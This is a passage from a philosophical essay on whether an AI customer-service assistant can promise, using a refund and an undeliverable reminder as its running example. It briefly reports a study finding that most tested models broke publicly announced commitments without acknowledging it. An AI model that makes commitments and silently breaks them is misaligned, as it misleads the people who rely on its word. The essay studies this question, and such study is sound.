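This changes less about who can promise than it may seem to, because even a resistor can make technical promises. The real change is to who is responsible, and the argument for it is weak. Burgess would extend responsibility to AI agents "where tracing responsibility becomes impractical". But the difficulty of tracing a decision to a person does not show that the machine can answer for it. If investigators cannot tell which of forty suppliers caused a fault in a car, they do not blame the car. Burgess also gives no test for when an AI agent has moved from one status to the next. Still, the middle status suits the furniture shop's assistant fairly well, because the assistant makes small decisions within a task that someone else has set, like Nickel's eight-year-old Lisa on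 her errand to buy flour.

### How a proxy differs from someone who promises for another

The resistor can be a proxy for its manufacturer without breaking Burgess's basic rule that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." This is because an intention can come from one agent and concern the behaviour of another. The resistor has a resistance of 500 ohms because the manufacturer intended it to, but the coloured bands concern only how the resistor will behave, not anything the manufacturer will do. Once the resistor has left the factory, the manufacturer no longer controls it.

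The manufacturer can still make promises about its own conduct, such as promising to replace any resistor that falls outside the 5 per cent tolerance. *Frequently Asked Questions about Promise Theory* explains all guarantees this way. Nobody can make an outcome certain, so a guarantee is only a further promise to do something else, such as refund the money, if the outcome fails.

Likewise, the shop's assistant can carry the shop's intention to pay refunds, because the shop built that intention into the assistant's instructions and tools. But the only promise the assistant can make for itself is to start the transfer.

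Burgess presents the rule as a fact about what agents can control, not as a moral prohibition. *Promise Theory* analyses "the courier will bring your sofa on Tuesday" as a promise to impose on the courier, meaning to tell the courier to come. Bergstra and Burgess state as a theorem that promises about the speaker's own behaviour, together with impositions, can replace any promise about someone else and give the same assurances. This is doubtful, because a shop that promised only to tell the courier has kept its promise once it has done so, even if no van arrives. Searle's speaker promises to see that the other person does it, which gives the customer more assurance. The shop could come closer to this by also promising to send a second courier if the first fails.

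The rule appears to exclude the view that the shop promises through its assistant, but that depends on what counts as one agent. The textbook lets us treat a car as a single agent or as a collection of wheels, doors and seats. An agent that contains other agents is a superagent, and it can make promises that none of its parts makes. For instance, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom jointly promise to be water. A superagent can also promise the behaviour of a part it has absorbed, because from the outside that part no longer acts independently.

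If we count the shop, its assistant and its payment system as one superagent, it promises both the refund and the reminder, but if we count them as separate agents, the refund and the reminder have different promisors. Burgess leaves the choice of boundary to whoever is describing the system, so the theory cannot settle which description should count when a customer complains. Settling that requires criteria from outside the theory, such as Ludwig's conditions for when a spokesperson's words commit a principal.

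### The refund as a delivery through a proxy

The shop refunds the customer through a payment service, so the refund fits the textbook's pattern for delivery through a proxy. E is the result the customer wants, having her money, and P is the payment service's act of delivering it. E(P) stands for two promises: the shop will bring about E if the payment service does P, and the shop has accepted the payment service's help. The full arrangement contains eight technical promises.

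| From | To | Technical promise | Meaning for the refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | Customer | +E(P) | You will have your money, with the payment service's help |
| Shop | Payment service | +E, −P | I will hand over the money and accept your delivery of it |
| Payment service | Shop | +P, −E | I will deliver the money and accept it from you |
| Payment service | Customer | +P(E) | I will deliver what the shop gives me |
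| Customer | Shop | −E(P) | I accept a refund by this route |
| Customer | Payment service | −P(E) | I accept the delivery |

In this pattern, an agent promises a result and not just an action. If a shop promises only to send a payment, it has done its part once the payment leaves, even if the bank rejects it. A shop that promises the customer will have her money must keep trying until she does and then stop, just as CFEngine stops changing a computer once the computer matches its policy.

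Writing the refund out also shows how the date could be wrong. Suppose the assistant writes "by Friday" on a Wednesday, but the payment service promises delivery only within five working days. The shop has then promised the refund sooner than the service it depends on has. The customer can't see this in the chat window, and she may have to wait until the following Wednesday even if the payment service keeps its promise.

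The shop could manage with fewer promises by sending an instruction to the payment service without waiting for confirmation, a method engineers call "fire and forget". Each party then deals only with the next one, so the number of promises grows in proportion to N, the number of intermediaries. But the shop never learns whether the money arrived, and if one link fails, someone has to start again.

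Full assurance takes many more promises. *Promise Theory* puts the total at 4N(N + 1) technical promises for N intermediaries, which gives eight for one intermediary, 24 for two and 48 for three. Doubling the length of a long chain roughly quadruples the total. The textbook's own list for three intermediaries has only twenty promises, because each intermediary there deals with its neighbours and the customer but not with everyone else. The shop then has to rely on the payment service to report what a bank further along has promised, and would not notice if the payment service misreported it.

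To remove that weakness, every party must give assurances to every other party, so the number of assurances grows with the square of N. A shop, a customer and three intermediaries form ten pairs, and with six intermediaries there are 28. Burgess notes that in practice people often decide to trust one another because so much checking is more than they can follow.

### The model, the program around it and the tools

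In his August paper, Burgess divides the assistant into parts. He uses "AI agent" to mean the coordinating program, or wrapper, around a language model. He treats the model and each software tool as separate agents with their own technical promises.

In the furniture shop, the wrapper would give the model a description of its job and the available tools, perhaps one that looks up orders and one that starts payments. When the customer asks for her money back, the wrapper accepts the request and passes it to the model with her order details. The model returns text and, if needed, an instruction to use a tool. The wrapper then decides whether to follow the instruction. The payment tool may reject the payment, for example if the amount exceeds the shop's cap. The wrapper checks the tool's result, sends it to the model for another recommendation, and repeats the cycle until it has a reply for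 the customer.

At each of these steps, Burgess holds the receiver responsible for what it accepts. The model does not have to respond to a prompt, and the wrapper does not have to act on the model's response. The model wrote the sentence about the refund and the reminder, but the wrapper passed it to the customer and so is responsible for it.

This division also shows which part of the software could promise the reminder. Burgess describes the model as stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of one exchange when it handles the next, so by Thursday it would have no record of the customer. Only the wrapper could keep the promise, if it had a scheduler and a record of the conversation.

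But a simple wrapper arguably doesn't decide anything. It displays whatever text the model returns, and Burgess writes that agents without autonomy "are fully determined by their users". The shop uses the wrapper to deal with customers, so for a simple assistant, his account makes the shop responsible. The software has a separate responsibility on this account only if the wrapper can actually reject what the model proposes.

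Burgess is less clear about who is ultimately responsible. He assigns the AI agent the "ultimate responsibility" for shielding the user from harm, the user the "final responsibility" for using the service at all, and the owner the "ultimate responsibility" for its AI agents. These statements are consistent if the agent is responsible for what it passes on, the user for choosing to use the service, and the owner for choosing to put the agent into service. But Burgess does not rank these responsibilities, so a customer whose money has not arrived cannot tell from his statements which party must now act.

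### The Downstream Principle

Burgess makes receivers responsible because of what he calls the Downstream Principle. In his terms, the agent offering something is upstream and the agent receiving it is downstream, and he holds that the downstream agent has the final power over the outcome. For example, a doctor can promise that pills will cure a patient, but the patient has to take them.

Burgess infers from this power that the receiver is responsible. A receiver who relies on one supplier could have arranged for a second, so if the supplier fails, the receiver "only has its own policy to blame". He extends this to chatbots, arguing that blaming the chatbot for a bad answer doesn't help the user.

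This is sensible advice for companies. The shop is downstream of the developer that trained the model, and it knows that models sometimes offer services they cannot perform. It can switch to another model or have its wrapper block any offer of a reminder. The principle is also reasonable advice for the customer, who can set an alarm on her phone in a few seconds.

It does much worse with the refund, because the customer can't get a second shop to repay what she paid the first. Bergstra and Burgess ask in the textbook, "But what if no alternative is available?" They suggest that an agent who fails to find a replacement may be negligent, unless other considerations prevent it from doing so. Burgess is stricter in his April paper. He argues that an agent with no choice but to rely on someone else has promised away its independence, and that users remain responsible for their use of a service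 because nobody forced them to use it.

But the customer chose to buy a sofa, and she may have had no say in whether a person or a machine would handle her refund. Burgess also says that users accept many risks when they agree to terms and conditions, though he admits that they often do so with little thought and long before anything goes wrong. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they chose to bear the loss.

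The best defence of Burgess is the distinction he and Bergstra draw between causal and moral responsibility. An agent's causal responsibility for an outcome depends on how free it is to obtain that outcome by choosing its partners. Moral responsibility, or culpability, is a human judgement about whether someone acted from good or bad intent, and they leave it to norms and law. The textbook states that the Downstream Principle is not a moral assessment, and that whoever makes a promise is responsible for keeping it, while the final recipient is responsible only for securing the outcome. On this reading, the principle describes what the customer can still do and does not imply that she deserves to lose her money. Because she cannot get the refund elsewhere, she also has little causal responsibility for it.

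This defence succeeds only if Burgess keeps the two kinds of responsibility separate, and he does not always do so in his August paper. The paper is about legal responsibility, and in it he warns that any attempt to blame the provider "is bound to end in frustration and conflict". That does not follow from the receiver's power to choose, because legislators may have good reasons to make shops pay for losses that careful customers could have avoided, as consumer protection rules sometimes do.

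Burgess reaches a more moderate conclusion. He allows that an agent's negligent policy about what it offers or accepts can shift the balance of blame. A shop's policy looks negligent in this sense if it lets its assistant offer reminders without a scheduler to send them.

### Promising without obligation

Many moral philosophers would deny that a technical promise is a promise at all. On Owens's account, for example, a promise gives the customer the right to require the reminder. If she gains no such right, "I will remind you" is only a statement of intention or a forecast, which Austin distinguished from a promise.

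Bergstra and Burgess expected this objection. They reject what they call "obligationism", the view that promises have a unique power to create an obligation and that this obligation is all there is to a promise, but they do not deny that promissory obligations exist. One of their arguments is that a deceptive promise is still a promise, although they find it hard to see the deceiver's announced intention as an obligation. Another is that a promise can concern the past, such as a promise that the cat has been fed, which leaves nothing to be done.

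Neither argument is strong. Austin would agree that the deceiver has promised, but would say this is why people can hold the deceiver to the promise. Someone who promises that she fed the cat is giving an assurance that she is telling the truth, which is a different use of "promise". Bergstra and Burgess themselves make an exception for a witness who promises in court to tell the truth, accepting that this promise creates an obligation and may not make sense without one.

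Bergstra and Burgess also cite an anthropological study of communities whose members do not regard promises as binding. The study concludes that promising does not exist there. Bergstra and Burgess conclude instead that people can live with a form of promising that creates no obligations. The evidence fits both conclusions, so this part of the dispute is about which practices count as promising.

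Burgess can avoid much of the dispute by applying his distinction between causal and moral responsibility here too. If a technical promise records only what an agent declares about behaviour it controls, it does not conflict with the philosophers' account of what one person owes another. But then he cannot say who is bound by "I will remind you". He can show that a customer who wants the message needs a wrapper with a scheduler. Computer scientists who model commitments between programs as debts have more to say about whether the software could also owe her the message.

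What his theory has in place of obligation is trust. An agent that fails to keep its promises becomes less credible, and others check on it more often or go elsewhere. Burgess gives a formula for how often a receiver will check:

v = √(2(V_R − V_S − risk)/ρ)

Here v is the rate of checking, V_S is the receiver's estimate of what the promiser will deliver, V_R measures the effort she puts into accepting it, and ρ reflects how involved she is. The risk term is the part of the shortfall she is willing to tolerate. If the remaining shortfall becomes four times as large, she checks twice as often. Burgess takes the equation's form from the physics of kinetic energy, not from observations of people, so the exact relationship is speculative, but the general idea is plausible. A customer who trusts the shop will wait until Friday, while one who missed an earlier reminder may look at her bank account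 every morning.

The shop has a reason to keep its word, because it loses sales when customers stop trusting it. The assistant has no sales to lose, so it is no worse off if customers stop believing its offers to send reminders, though the shop may replace it or change its instructions.

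## The view that an AI system could promise in its own right

Some writers think an AI system could make a promise in its own right. Promisors need not be human, since companies make promises every day. To defend the view, these writers need to show that a machine can have intentions, can understand that its words bind it, has the standing to bind itself, and can be sanctioned if it breaks a promise. The last condition seems hard to meet for an assistant with nothing to lose. Theories differ on how much each condition requires, and some drop one or more of them.

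### What it takes to have an intention

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an undemanding test for whether a thing has beliefs and desires. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can apply physics to it, assume that it will work as its designer intended, or treat it as a rational agent, by working out what it ought to believe and want in its position and expecting it to act accordingly. People who play against a chess computer treat it as a rational agent, because they can't follow its circuits and haven't read its program. Dennett held that a thing really has beliefs and desires if this third method predicts its behaviour reliably and in many situations. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) explains in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* that this approach lets us credit a system with beliefs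 and desires before anyone has found them inside it.

Dennett's method works well on the furniture shop's assistant while the chat is open. We can predict that it will ask for an order number, because it "wants" to settle the refund and "believes" it needs the number. The method works badly for the reminder. A person who intended to send a message on Thursday would send it, or at least notice the obstacle and look for another way. An assistant without a scheduler does nothing on Thursday, so by Dennett's test it probably had no such intention, though an assistant with a scheduler could pass.

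The computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a more exact definition in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), based on what they called a persistent goal. An agent x has p as a persistent goal if:

- x wants p to become true;
- x believes that p is not true yet; and
- x will keep the goal at least until it believes either that p is true or that p can never be true.

To intend an action is to have a persistent goal of doing it knowingly rather than by accident. Cohen and Levesque also allowed a goal to depend on a reason, so that the agent may drop the goal when the reason no longer holds. The reminder is an example, since it is no longer needed if the refund arrives on Wednesday.

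A fairly simple program could come close to meeting this definition. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a scheduler and a task list. The software records "message the customer on Thursday", tries again if the email bounces, and deletes the entry only once the message is sent or the customer closes her account. If stored records can count as beliefs and goals, this software intends to send the reminder. But its goal would be in the task list, not in the language model that wrote the sentence.

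### Plans inside language models

Dennett's critics reply that a description can be useful for prediction without being true. Researchers have therefore looked inside language models for states that work like intentions. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." Before writing the second line, it had activated an internal representation of "rabbit". Altering that representation changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

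Hanna and Ameisen (2026) drew a definition from this result in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*: a model plans only if its representation of a later word causes it both to write that word and to write a context that fits it. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One test sentence began "Someone who handles financial records is", so the model had to choose "an" before it could write "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably, and the smallest always chose "a". Switching off the representation of "accountant" made a correct "an" less likely, and amplifying it fivefold often led models to choose correctly where they had failed before. But even the larger models seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

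Hanna and Ameisen require causal evidence because researchers can often predict a model's later words from its internal activity even when the model is not planning. For example, a program that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on is predictable without planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) makes the same distinction between information a model contains and information it uses. By that standard, *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) offers weaker evidence, because it measures how well internal activity predicts later words. It found that the signs of planning faded sharply for words further ahead but grew stronger as the context filled up.

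These results may understate what current models can do, because Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe a model with 70 billion parameters as at least 20 times smaller than the leading systems. By that estimate, the largest model whose workings Hanna and Ameisen traced would be at least a hundred times smaller than those systems.

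The philosopher Iwan Williams compares such findings with five marks of human intentions, which he explains in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*. An intention directs behaviour instead of describing the world. It can concern the distant future and leave details open, and it shapes further planning. It also involves commitment, meaning that it settles a choice between competing desires until there is good reason to reopen it. Besides the "rabbit" example, Williams considers function vectors, internal states that represent a task. When researchers insert the vector for finding opposites while a model processes the word "common", the model answers "rare". He finds the resemblance to intentions fairly strong for planning, partial for several other marks, and weakest for commitment.

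That weakens the case for a machine promisor, because promising requires commitment more than the ability to plan a rhyme. The plans in these studies are also plans to write certain words. On Searle's analysis, even an insincere promisor must intend to become responsible, and a plan to write "remind" is not an intention to owe anyone a reminder. It is also unclear how researchers would recognise such an intention. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for attributing goals to AI agents. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers cannot identify intentions from a model's internal features without evidence about its behaviour, which is partly a return to Dennett's emphasis on behaviour.

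### Grasping that one is bound

Language models can explain promises well. If asked about the reminder, the assistant could say that the customer may release it from its promise but that it may not release itself. But a system can explain promises without making any, just as a person can explain the rules of chess without playing.

Fleig-Goldstein borrows the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's idea that commitment to a norm is more than a tendency to follow it. A committed person must be prepared to criticise herself or accept criticism after a lapse, and to try to do better. She can therefore break a norm and still be committed to it. A scheduler that sends every reminder on time follows a norm without being committed to it. If the customer complains on Friday, the shop's assistant will probably apologise. But if it doesn't remember the complaint, it may offer the next customer the same reminder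 an hour later, so the apology is poor evidence of commitment.

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a test that does not depend on finding mental states. He argues that a system has a commitment if it has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity. A system with this capacity adapts its methods when its own limits change, so that it continues to do as well as those limits allow. For example, if the shop halved the number of messages its assistant could send, a committed assistant might combine several reminders into one email.

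This is a good test of whether a system really pursues an aim, but the promisee also has a say in what a promise requires. If the customer writes on Wednesday that she no longer needs the reminder, an assistant that keeps finding new ways to deliver it has misunderstood what it owed her. A test for promising would have to check whether the system responds when the right person releases it from the promise or complains.

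Evidence of this kind of understanding is mixed. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* that most of the models they tested broke publicly announced commitments without verbalising any awareness of it. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can sometimes detect and name a concept researchers have inserted into their internal activity. If this ability extends to a model's plans, "I intend to remind you" could sometimes be an accurate report.

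### Singh's social commitments

The computer scientist Munindar Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, thinks it is a mistake to look for commitments inside the agents that have them. Cohen and Levesque defined what he calls a psychological commitment, an agent's attachment to its own plans. A social commitment is a public relation in which one party owes something to another. He writes it as:

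C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

As in the longer formula of Tang and colleagues, the debtor owes the creditor an outcome (the consequent) once a condition (the antecedent) holds. The commitment is "detached" once the antecedent is true and "discharged" once the consequent is true. A debtor whose commitment is detached but never discharged has violated it. The reminder becomes:

C(assistant, customer, Thursday arrives, reminder sent)

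The commitment detaches on Thursday, no message goes out, and the assistant has violated it.

A commitment of this kind does not require a mental state. If a friend promises us a lift and doesn't turn up, Singh argues, we can say that he violated his commitment without knowing whether he forgot or had an emergency. Singh also describes an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline cannot have the goal of seating everyone, yet it is committed to every passenger. Similarly, the assistant could be committed to sending the reminder without intending to send it.

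Singh thinks a debtor creates a commitment by declaring it in the right circumstances. The psychologist Cristiano Castelfranchi thinks the creditor must also accept it, partly because someone could otherwise "commit" to harming her. Singh replies that she can ignore an unwelcome commitment or release the debtor from it. He points out that a customer may read a shop's offer, say nothing for a while and then buy on those terms, so the offer must have been valid all along. On his view, the customer in our example would have a claim to the reminder even if she closed the chat window without answering.

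Convention determines which circumstances are right. A stockbroker's price quote only reports the last known trade, while a shop's is usually an offer to sell. The best argument that a machine could have the standing to promise follows from this. If people who trade in a marketplace agree that software can be a debtor there, its lack of a human mind is no obstacle. In Singh's account, the marketplace is the "organisational context", which can penalise a debtor who defaults. For example, eBay can revoke a seller's credentials.

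Singh's account has limits as a theory of machine promises. He says obligations have a moral connotation that commitments lack, so a machine could have a social commitment without owing anyone a moral duty. His formula also works as well with the shop as debtor as with the assistant. A party becomes a debtor through its own communications, but the assistant composed the sentence and the shop published it, and the formula does not settle whose communication it was.

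The assistant also has less control over its conduct than human promisors usually have. A prisoner can promise to write to his sister. He needs the guards to post the letter, but he decides whether to write it. The shop decides whether its assistant runs on Thursday and can rewrite the instructions that determine what the assistant does. A marketplace could still treat the assistant as a debtor, but it would have to decide what to do when the shop prevented the assistant from paying its debts.

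### What sanctions could reach a machine

On Singh's account, debtors can cancel their commitments at will, provided they face consequences for doing so without a good reason. A merchant may cancel and refund the customer if a tsunami destroys the factory, but should expect a penalty for cancelling because someone else has offered more. Sanctions are therefore essential to commitment, and Butlin and Viebahn reach a similar conclusion about assertion.

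In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn argue that anything that asserts must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and must be open to sanction by those it deals with. A model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, but further training for correctness may enable it to pass. As Williams and Bayne explain in *Chatting with Bots*, Butlin and Viebahn divide openness to sanction into three conditions. People must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Chatbots meet the first two, since people keep track of how reliable they are and developers use human ratings to train them, but they fail the third because losing credibility isn't bad for them.

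Butlin and Viebahn illustrate the problem with a thermometer that has a feedback button. When enough users press it to report a wrong reading, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. The complaints change what it does, but they do not punish it, because nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have interests. They saw little reason to think that current chatbots met either condition. This could change, and Beckmann and Butlin cite more recent work in which Butlin argues that language models can form something like desires.

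A promisee can demand performance or compensation, as well as think less of the promisor. Suppose the shop gives its assistant a small monthly budget for compensating customers it fails to remind. The money may be all the customer wants, but it came from the shop, and the assistant is worse off only if it had some other use for it. If the assistant has no interests of its own, it has merely passed on the shop's compensation.

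### From asserting to promising

Williams and Bayne take a middle position on whether chatbots can assert anything. They note that chatbots can switch between informing, joking and asking, and can defend a claim or retract it when someone shows that it is wrong. But chatbots may not fully understand their words and may lack beliefs and intentions. Chatbots also reason unreliably about other minds and have no clear stake in their own credibility. Williams and Bayne compare them to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She comes close to asserting that she went to the zoo, though she may lack some of what a full assertion requires. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion, and they think chatbots do it too, though with different strengths and weaknesses from a child's.

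They reject the idea that a chatbot only asserts things on someone else's behalf. With a general-purpose chatbot, they say, there is usually no clear principal. They also borrow a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Comparing the chatbot to someone reading out a script ignores how much it contributes. But if it is like a spokesperson who chooses her words, it must have the mental abilities that were in doubt. The first objection is weak in the furniture shop case, where the principal is easy to identify. The dilemma is more serious, and it resembles the difficulty of fitting a machine into Ludwig's account of spokespersons.

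Williams and Bayne also reject fictionalism, which Mallory (2023) defends in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*. On this view, people who talk to a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe, as children do when they treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. They object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. Promises raise a further difficulty, because the customer who relies on the reminder does not think she is playing a game and may plan her week around the reminder.

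Part of their argument does not apply to promising. Someone who asserts something false should retract it, so a chatbot's readiness to do so makes it more like an asserter. But a promisor cannot take back her word just because keeping it becomes awkward. An assistant that says "I'm sorry, I can't actually send reminders" as soon as the customer questions it is right to correct itself, but the correction does not release it from any promise it may have made.

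Unlike an assertion, a promise also has to be kept after it is made. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) reports the view that language systems should not make promises because they cannot follow through once an interaction ends. The objection is fair for a chatbot without memory or a scheduler, but shops can now supply both.

The idea of a partial speech act is harder to apply to promises than to assertions. Green and Michel doubt that anything can be a speech act "in part, or to some degree", citing promising as one example. A toddler's "zoo!" can be useful even if it is only partly an assertion, because her parents still learn where she went. It is less clear what a partial promise would give the customer, since she either has a claim to the reminder or does not. Still, parents take a young child's promise to tidy her room seriously enough to remind her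 of it and show disappointment, without holding her fully responsible. A "proto-promise" by the assistant might likewise justify correcting it without giving the customer a claim to compensation. That would describe many exchanges with chatbots well, but it would not make the assistant a full promisor.

### The comparison with companies

Companies are the best evidence that a promisor need not be human. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be an agent if it forms beliefs and goals and acts on them in a reasonably consistent way. Its views may differ from those of every member, as in Ludwig's chess club. List and Pettit hold that such a group is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions, none of which explicitly requires a brain or feelings: it faces a choice that matters morally, it can understand and judge what is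 at stake, and it has the control it needs to choose.

List extends the comparison in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues tentatively that AI systems, like companies, could qualify as responsible moral agents under certain conditions, though he does not suggest that being able to pursue goals is enough. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or someone else has taken on the liability.

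But companies contain people who can be held to account. When the furniture shop promises a refund, its staff understand what a promise is, its managers can decide to keep it, and its owners lose money if customers stop buying. A company meets all four conditions for promising partly through these people. We can't say the same of the assistant unless we count the shop's staff as part of it, and then the promise begins to look like the shop's.

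A defender of machine promises could reply that the people matter less than they seem to. If the shop gradually replaced every employee with software, its promises would not lapse when the last clerk left. It would still own stock and have a bank account, and customers could still claim their refunds. This reply is strong on intention and understanding, because software would be doing the staff's work. It is weaker on sanction, because the owners would still bear the losses. Without owners, the shop would have money but nobody who minded losing it, and it is unclear whether taking the money would be a sanction or only a way of paying the customer.

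A promisor's assets can make up for a lack of intention to perform. The overbooked airline did not intend to seat every passenger, but it can compensate those it leaves behind, so passengers have good reason to treat its tickets as commitments. Even if researchers found an intention to send the reminder in the assistant, the assistant would have nothing of its own to offer the customer if it failed to send it.

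### Which thing would be bound

A promise to do something on Thursday needs a promisor that still exists on Thursday, and "the assistant" could refer to several things. One is the model, meaning the design and the numerical weights that the developer produced in training. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are not talking to the model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he objects that a model is abstract, does not change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different settings to count as one coherent agent. A model would also be an odd promisor because the same weights may serve thousands of businesses, so it would have obligations to all their customers without containing a record of any of those obligations.

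A copy of the model running on a particular machine is no better a candidate for making the promise. Chalmers points out that a company may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and a third in California. A single chip can also handle several conversations at once. The machine that produced the offer of a reminder may have nothing more to do with the customer a minute later.

Chalmers prefers an entity tied to the conversation. A forum post, *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, compares this entity to an online shopping cart. The cart may run on computers around the world, but the customer can return to it and find her sofa still there. Chalmers distinguishes a virtual instance, which is one model taking part in one conversation, from a thread, which continues if another model takes over the conversation. If the shop upgrades its model on Wednesday night, the virtual instance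 that offered the reminder is gone by Thursday, but the thread can continue.

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, thinks that no such speaker persists. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he considers too little to make a single mind. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the model also carries forward information from its earlier processing. By their calculation, when the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 predicts the word or word fragment after the first hundred, it draws on 64,000 streams of this information. They therefore favour the virtual instance over the thread. They may be right about minds, but promises seem to need less continuity. Singh allows a debtor to delegate a commitment to a new debtor, much as a departing employee can hand her files to a colleague, so the new model could take over the reminder.

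The more practical problem with tying the obligation to a conversation is that the customer may not return to it. If she opens a new chat on Friday to complain, she will reach a different thread, which promised her nothing, and she would reasonably regard that distinction as an excuse.

The trained character is another candidate. Developers train models to behave as a particular kind of assistant, and Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that the mind, if there is one, belongs to this persona. The persona might be confined to one conversation or shared by all the conversations in which the model adopts it. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) points out that people feel able to recognise Claude from its behaviour without knowing which underlying entity persists. But recognising a familiar manner doesn't tell a customer who is bound by the promise made to her. A character shared by many businesses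 also has the same problem as the model, since it would be bound by promises made in all of them and have no record of what it had promised.

The deployed service is the best candidate for the one making the promise. It consists of the model and its instructions, memory, scheduler and customer records, and customers know it by one name. It can continue after its model is replaced, keep the reminder in its task list and answer a complaint in a new chat. Customers can learn to distrust it, and the shop can restrict what the service may offer.

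However, the service is also the hardest candidate to separate from the shop. A department store's customer service desk keeps records and may have a reputation of its own, but when the desk promises a refund, the store owes it. The shop can change or remove any part of its assistant, and it owns whatever the assistant uses to make amends. To owe anything in its own right, the service would need assets that the shop could not take back at will, and it could own them only if the law made it a legal person.

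## The view that nobody has promised anything

The assistant currently owns nothing it could use to make amends, and nobody at the furniture shop authorised the reminder, so some philosophers conclude that nobody promised it. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) notes that general discussions of language models and speech acts tend to focus on why the models cannot genuinely perform such acts.

A promise needs someone who commits to doing something. The software that composed "I will remind you the day before" had no intention of committing to anything. The shop could have committed itself, but it didn't choose the sentence. If neither made a commitment, nobody made the promise that the customer read. This reasoning is much less convincing for the refund, because the shop told the assistant to settle refunds.

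### Words without an author

In *Authorship and ChatGPT* (2024), van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker hold that ChatGPT's texts have no author and that it cannot make promises. They place its output somewhere between ordinary writing and a snail's trail that happens to read "I love you", which nobody who watched the snail would take for a declaration of love. ChatGPT's output differs from the trail because training, not luck, makes its sentences readable.

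They test the sentence "I promise to help you paint your house" against an account by the philosopher William Alston, who built on Searle's. A speaker promises a hearer to do something if and only if, in uttering the words, she:

- takes responsibility for being able to do it, for the hearer's wanting it done, and for intending to do it;
- places herself under an obligation to do it; and
- intends the hearer to realise that she can do it and that he wants it done.

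Taking responsibility for something means opening oneself to blame if it turns out not to be true. Van Woudenberg and colleagues think ChatGPT meets none of the conditions. On this account, the assistant can't promise a reminder because blaming it would make no sense, not because it lacks a scheduler. A person with no phone can still promise to call, and her friends can blame her when she doesn't.

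Opponents give the example of a student who asks ChatGPT to promise that a rewritten essay will be clearer. It answers "Yes", and the new version is clearer. They argue that if promising is a social practice, ChatGPT should count as taking part, since it accepts requests, usually follows through and apologises when it fails. Van Woudenberg and colleagues reply that the example shows only that one kind of output regularly follows another. Keeping a promise, they say, involves taking responsibility for doing the thing, and binding oneself by words alone is an exercise of will. They see no reason to credit ChatGPT with a will, because they think the way it calculates each next word explains its behaviour without beliefs or intentions.

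That last step has become harder to defend since Hanna and Ameisen found signs of planning inside language models, but the argument from blame doesn't need it. That argument is also stronger than the one in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, which would fail if models turned out to understand causal relations. Van Woudenberg and colleagues limit their claim to present systems and accept that a future one might make promises.

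They also deny that the developer is the author of the system's output. In their view, OpenAI is responsible for making ChatGPT available, as a publisher is responsible for publishing a book, but it does not have an author's responsibility for each text ChatGPT produces.

Someone can still adopt the words later, much as a principal, on Ludwig's account, can endorse what a spokesperson said without authority. If the watcher's partner writes "Really! —Elizabeth" under the snail's trail, the trail becomes a declaration of love. Similarly, a greeting card that reads "You're awesome!" becomes encouragement only when a friend signs it.

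Van Woudenberg and colleagues go further and count an executive as the author of a letter that a secretary wrote without instructions, if the secretary knows the executive's mind. An assistant that settles refunds by the shop's rules resembles such a secretary, so this concession supports the view that the shop promised the refund, but not the view that it promised the reminder.

### Which objections to chatbot apologies apply to promises

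When the reminder fails to arrive and the customer complains, the assistant will probably say it is sorry. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) argues that chatbots cannot genuinely apologise. In one example, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost $130. Copilot wrote that it was really sorry, asked what the topic had been and offered correct information this time. It added that it wanted to "help make things right", but offered no money.

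Magnus and colleagues compare such messages with what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. Its twelve features include accepting responsibility, feeling sorrow or guilt, and committing oneself to reform. A rote apology, such as the recording a bank plays to apologize for a delay, is at the other extreme. They conclude that even a chatbot's most elaborate apology is no more than a rote one.

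Several of the reasons Magnus and colleagues give about apologies also apply to promises. Apologising and promising both do more than report a fact, so a chatbot that could make assertions might still be unable to do either. Both acts also concern the speaker. When someone says "I am angry", we conclude that she is angry, not that we are. A chatbot produces "I" because its training text is full of first-person sentences, and Magnus and colleagues doubt that it has first-person beliefs. But someone who promises to send a reminder must think of sending it as something she herself will do. A categorical apology also includes a promise not to repeat the wrong.

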